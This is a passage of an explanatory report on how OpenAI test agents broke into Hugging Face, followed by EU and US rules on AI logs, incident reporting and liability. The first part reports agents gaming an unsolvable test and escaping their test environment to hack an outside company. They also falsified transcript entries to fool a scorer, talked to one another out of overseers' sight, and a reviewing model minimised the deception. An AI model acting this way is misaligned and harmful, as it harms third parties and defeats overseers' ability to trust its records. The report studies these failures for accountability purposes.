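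| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | GPT-5.6 Sol's search of all transcripts | Moderate, since a few stronger cases could have escaped the search |
| No agent had rewritten earlier entries in its transcript by 13 July | GPT-5.6 Sol's search of all transcripts | They found no case but cannot rule one out |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that had asked obeyed, although it was using a hacked machine at the time. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

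### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain some false records of tool calls, where the command or result shown is not the real one. This figure counts transcripts, so a transcript with one false entry among thousands counts the same as one with fifty. The investigators don't estimate the share of false entries, but every case they found was a small and obvious test.

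The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about. Skilful falsifications would also be harder to find than clumsy ones. The investigators argue that agents would have made intermediate attempts before managing large, invisible changes, and they saw no such attempts. This is a good argument, but it relies on the same transcripts that the agents were trying to alter.

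The agents usually did not tamper with their written reasoning, even though it openly described their plans. OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning, and the investigators think the agents may have learned from this to disregard whether a scorer would read it. The reasoning was therefore valuable in this case for checking the record of the agents' actions.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. However, the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither party explains the discrepancy.

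Where a company stores its logs affects whether agents can alter them. Agents often edited the log files they could reach on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Separate storage protects an entry only after it arrives, so it can't guarantee that the entry was true. The message board was less secure. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit it fairly easily. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone altered it significantly, but they had no transcripts from that day to check.

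### Relying on a model that took part

Many of the transcripts are several million tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only that long, one person would need 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, or more than thirty years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

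These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model defended the behaviour by arguing that other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident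 that they would have noticed if it had.

Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using another company's model. The METR and Redwood team could have reduced it by having a second developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts, if OpenAI had allowed it.

### Causes in the run and causes in training

The transcripts are good evidence about the cause within the run. Agents with impossible tasks were trying to pass, expected a scorer to catch them if they cheated, and found hundreds of others with the same problem. The cause in training is whatever made the model respond to such circumstances by breaking into another company instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Repairing the tasks would remove only the first cause, so the model might do something similar when it meets another unforeseen obstacle.

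OpenAI's figures support the explanation from within the run. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. Agents with unsolvable tasks presumably kept going for longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of the impossible task from that of the extra time.

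Replay could have distinguished between the two. An investigator could give the same model a solvable task with the same budget, or an impossible task without the message board, and see whether it still looked for a way out. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, the main one under investigation, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from running such tests.

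On the cause in training, OpenAI searched its records of past training runs and found three habits that might explain the attack:

- **Cheating.** One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating of this general kind increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model.
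- **Probing its surroundings.** When tools were missing or broken, agents learned to search for others that OpenAI hadn't meant them to use. This became more common over one of the runs.
- **Improvised communication.** In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during one run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to collaborate through an official tool.

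OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent. Together, these findings offer a plausible explanation of the attack, and a far more useful one than the transcripts alone could provide. But they show only that the habits grew during training, not how much each contributed to the attack. OpenAI could investigate this by retraining a model without the rewarded cheating, or by comparing saved versions from before and after May in a sealed copy of the test, but it reports no such experiment.

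GPT-5.6 Sol's agents account for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, which is a reason not to attribute the whole incident to one unusual model. The investigators don't say how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, so these counts don't show which model was more likely to join in.

In late July, METR had described what an independent inquiry into an agent's tendencies should cover. Wijk and colleagues list three of those topics that they did not cover: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The first would require records from other tests and everyday use. The second would require experiments with the model itself, and the third would require its training data, rewards and earlier versions. OpenAI provided none of this beyond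 the transcripts and its staff's answers, and it removed from the published report some details of how it had trained the research model.

### OpenAI's remedies

By 26 August, OpenAI had made or announced changes aimed at both kinds of cause:

| Problem | Kind of cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet and one another through a shared server | Run | Removed the server from agents' test environments and added several independent barriers |
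| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | Run | Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and a rule to pause if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Training | Wider use of automated graders that discourage such behaviour, and limits beyond which staff must intervene in a training run |
| Agents trusted messages from strangers | Training | Training and tests that make agents more resistant to unverified messages |

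The barriers should contain an agent whatever its reasons, but the changes to training depend on a correct diagnosis. If persistence mattered more than rewarded cheating, for example, better graders might leave much of the problem in place.

OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with its ordinary safeguards, which are the instructions and software it gives its public coding agents. These reduced the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99 percent. This suggests that an agent's instructions strongly influence such behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the tendency came from or how often it would return under different instructions.

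The company also says that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed and checked the monitoring already knowing what had happened. Its staff had also received an alert about the same test in June and decided to let it run, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the earlier warning.

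### Objections to the inquiry

The strongest criticisms of the METR and Redwood inquiry rest on its own disclosures. OpenAI chose the period under review, agreed the questions, supplied the records and the model that read them, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the training in which agents first learned to leave messages and the week in which agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's response, although the missed warnings are among the most important facts about the incident.

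The investigators say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except in cases they mark in the text.

OpenAI didn't pay for the inquiry, and it twice invited the investigators back when they reported gaps in their data. They found unflattering facts, such as the falsified records, that outsiders could not have found without this access. The arrangement compares well with the one at Cruise, which hired the law firm that reviewed its conduct. Still, Wijk and colleagues could only request records, not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company's cooperation throughout.

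Neither report assigns responsibility for the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The transcripts contain much about the agents' intentions, but a criminal court would ask what people at OpenAI knew and intended.

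## Legal duties to register systems, keep logs and explain failures

Outside investigators could study the transcripts of OpenAI's agents only because the company agreed to supply them. If the law required companies to keep records, report failures and hand over evidence, investigators would not have to rely on that goodwill. The European Union has written such duties into law for some AI systems, though most of the duties have yet to take effect. California's attorney general is using older laws against OpenAI.

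### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

In its non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots. An EU-wide register would list advanced robots in the categories where this was necessary. One option was to give each robot a number linked to a compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and any limit on what it would pay for damaged property. Advanced robots would also carry a "black box" to record every transaction and the logic behind their decisions. After an accident, investigators would have access to the source code, input data and construction details.

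The Parliament's reasons resemble Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. It thought existing law covered harm traceable to a specific person who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience might act in ways nobody could foresee, and the injured person would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the damage. The Parliament wanted a trainer's responsibility to grow with the length of the robot's training, but warned against confusing what people had taught the robot with what it had learned by itself. To tell these apart, an investigator would need training records as well as the black box.

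The resolution defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so its register would have left out software-only agents. The Commission never proposed a register of individual robots.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers software as well as machines, and its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The most detailed duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and sorting emergency patients. Annex I lists existing safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices, and AI systems count as high-risk if they form part of those products and need outside approval. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment postponed them. Article 12, on logs, will now apply to Annex III systems from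 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law.

Suppose a public hospital in Cork in 2028 uses an agent that reads messages to the emergency department, judges how urgent each one is and books the sender an appointment. A Danish company developed the agent and sells it under its own name, so it is the "provider" under the Act. The hospital is the deployer. The agent is high-risk because it sorts emergency patients.

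A patient named Ana Ruiz writes in Spanish that her *pecho* hurts and translates the message on her phone. *Pecho* can mean either chest or breast, and the phone translates it as "breast". The agent books her into the breast clinic in three weeks' time. Two days later she has a heart attack that causes permanent damage.

The Act gives the company and the hospital these duties:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period or deadline |
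|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Company | Design the agent to record events automatically | Over the agent's lifetime |
| 16 | Company | Put its name and contact address on the agent or its documents | Before sale |
| 49 | Company | Register itself and the agent in an EU database | Before sale |
| 49 | Hospital, as a public body | Register its use of the agent | Before use |
| 19 | Company | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
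| 26 | Hospital | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Hospital | Tell the company, then the authorities, about a serious incident | Immediately |
| 73 | Company | Report the incident to the Irish authority | Within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies |
| 73 | Company | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault | Without delay |

A serious incident is one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report disruptions of critical infrastructure and widespread breaches of the law within two days. The deadline runs from when the company or the hospital learns of the incident, but the company must report immediately once it establishes that the agent caused the harm or is reasonably likely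 to have done so. It may send an incomplete report first.

Under Article 73, the company must also inform the authorities before it alters the agent in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Engineers want to patch a dangerous fault at once, and without this rule they might destroy evidence by overwriting the version that made the mistake.

Software that sorts patients by urgency may also count as a medical device. If it does, device rules would govern most of the incident reports, and the later starting date might apply.

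### What an investigator could obtain

The EU database would give an investigator the company's name and address and the agent's stated purpose. It has one entry for the product, however many hospitals run copies of it, so the investigator would need the hospital's records to find the copy that dealt with Ms Ruiz.

The Irish authority could demand the logs under the company's control, the technical documentation, the training and testing data and, if those prove insufficient, the source code. It would therefore have most of the access that the Parliament wanted in 2017. Ms Ruiz would have much less access. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation from the hospital of the agent's role in the decision and its main elements, but not to the log.

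The Act leaves the company to make the choices that determine whether the log would explain the booking. Article 12 requires the log to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the agent after its sale and supervise its operation. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The Danish company could argue that it was enough to record the time, the urgency score and the chosen clinic, although these entries would show the wrong booking without the word that led to it.

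aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 12 more generously. It recommends logging each result in a form that lets engineers identify the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, and keeping identifiers that link a model to its training data and to the run that produced it. An engineer with that log would find the phrase "breast pain" in Ms Ruiz's message. The Spanish original would still be missing, because the translation took place on her phone.

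Even full records of inputs, outputs and tool calls may not be enough to explain a failure when people and AI systems share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which the usual logs don't capture. For example, if a nurse was supposed to check every booking but believed that the agent sent her only the doubtful ones, the agent's log wouldn't show her misunderstanding.

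The duty to keep logs also covers only those the company or hospital controls. If the agent relies on a model hosted by a third company, the best transcript may be on that company's servers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of thirty experts, warns that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important events happened earlier, in another party's service. The Act requires the Danish company to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agreement would help if it covered logs of individual requests.

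### Agents outside the high-risk group

An agent that only offered open appointments to patients whom a doctor had already referred would probably not be high-risk. Its developer would then have no duty under these articles to log its actions or report its failures. Patients would still have a right to know they were dealing with an AI system, but no right to know whose it was. The same would apply to the furniture shop's returns agent if it operated in the EU.

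The Act imposes separate duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. These duties cover the model, so they don't require a log for each agent built on it.

This division by use is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it requires lawmakers to predict which uses will be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which is not on the Annex III list.

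### How records matter in a claim for damages

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Jenkins and colleagues note that it makes clear that software, including an AI system, can be a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes these easier to prove in several ways that depend on records.

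If Ms Ruiz sued the Danish company, the case might proceed like this:

1. She produces the booking and her medical records, which are enough to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
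3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the harm is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

The court would presume a defect too if the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of an agent that lacks a logging function required by EU or national law. A company that ignored Article 12 could therefore face this presumption in court as well as a fine. If the technology is so complex that Ms Ruiz would have excessive difficulty proving her case even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company may try to rebut each of these presumptions.

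Ms Ruiz would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, but under the AI Act the company might lawfully delete the log after six months. It could then reply that the log was no longer at its disposal, and she would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. A company confident in its product has a reason to keep logs longer, since it may need them to rebut her claim, but one that expects them to be damaging has a reason to delete them as soon as it can.

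The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss such as a misdirected refund. It also doesn't govern a claim that the hospital was careless. In 2022 the Commission proposed similar help with evidence for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Products that go on learning

A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for software updates under its control.

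This answers Matthias's example of a learning lift that stranded an executive on the 34th floor fairly directly. The manufacturer could not escape liability just because the lift had taught itself the behaviour. A passenger with a broken arm might recover damages, but the executive could not recover anything for his missed meeting.

The manufacturer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence. It must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. In a 1997 case between the Commission and the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did.

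The Danish company would probably fail this test. Both meanings of *pecho* are in any Spanish dictionary, and the company could have tested the agent on translated messages, even if nobody there thought of a patient's phone mistranslating the word.

A fault hidden in a neural network's weights is harder to judge. In 2001 the English High Court heard the claims of patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, many of them before any test could detect the virus in donated blood. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection. By analogy, developers could not plead ignorance of each new failure, because they know that models sometimes misread unusual inputs. A developer could reply that knowing models sometimes fail is much less specific than knowing some blood is infected. If such general knowledge were enough, the defence would never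 be available for AI. The better test is probably whether a competent developer could have found this kind of failure with the methods available.

Logs can weaken the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. As long as the manufacturer controls the product, discoveries made after the sale count against it. If the agent's logs from other hospitals contained two earlier mistranslations, the company could hardly use this defence. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the previous directive.

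### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

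The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", which can seem to contradict the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Bonta treats that knowledge as a reason to blame the company, unlike Matthias, who sees a machine's unpredictability as grounds for excusing the people behind it.

Bonta's reasoning is sound if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. Courts in negligence cases often take that view. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision in a Scottish case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left open. Nobody could have expected the explosion that followed, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the workmen's employer was liable. By the same reasoning, OpenAI need not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face if it could have predicted that hacking agents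 running without their usual safeguards might get out and hack someone. Its alert in June about the agents' improvised message board strengthens this argument. But Bonta's claims are not for negligence, and a court may define the foreseeable harm more narrowly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its strengthened safeguards. His first point could help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it would not help much with foreseeability, since a challenge that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

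The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give the attorney general's office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, although it admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office. If the allegations are accurate, the state had to sue with much less information than OpenAI showed the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

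Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would presumably fail under this rule too. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the law doesn't settle which company should pay when one firm's agent hands a task to a second firm's agent, which calls a third. She proposes mandatory logs at every handover, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One possible rule would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. An injured person would then have someone to sue, and the developer could use the logs to show that someone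 else was at fault.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission is examining the same attack, along with an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

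Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, so lawyers can disagree about whether the exemption ended when the agents reached real servers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission's view that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel,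 told Soares that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions, because the Act is product legislation focused on placing products on the market.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a model can evidently do harm before anyone sells it, but the companies' reading has support in the wording of the exemption. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. If OpenAI had already released the model in July, the exemption would be harder to invoke for those agents.

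A similar problem arises under the Product Liability Directive. Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. An examiner could learn that only from the company's own records.

Reporting duties also work only if companies comply. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

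### Privacy limits on detailed logs

A full log of the Cork agent would contain the symptoms of everyone who wrote to the emergency department. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, must delete it when it is no longer needed, and must take special care with health information. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

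These principles conflict with the purpose of a diagnostic log. The hospital can easily justify keeping records it expects to need, but not details that matter only after an unforeseen failure, such as the exact wording of a patient's message. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They use a medical agent as their example. They argue that engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict, because people have to decide how much privacy to give up for accountability.

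They suggest several ways to protect privacy, including layered audit trails, restricted access, selective disclosure and different retention rules for routine data and evidence. At the Cork hospital, staff might see only the time, software version and booking for each patient. The hospital could encrypt the full messages so that only an authorised investigator could open them, and delete them after six months unless someone had reported an incident. Cryptographic checks would reveal any tampering. Jenkins and colleagues propose judging such a system by whether developers, regulators, patients and courts can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

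That is a good test. The design would have worked for Ms Ruiz, who had a heart attack within two days, but it would work less well for a patient whose cancer the agent mistook for something minor if nobody discovered the error for a year.

Data-protection law can also help an injured person. The GDPR lets Ms Ruiz request the personal data the hospital holds about her, which would normally include the log entries about her. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.
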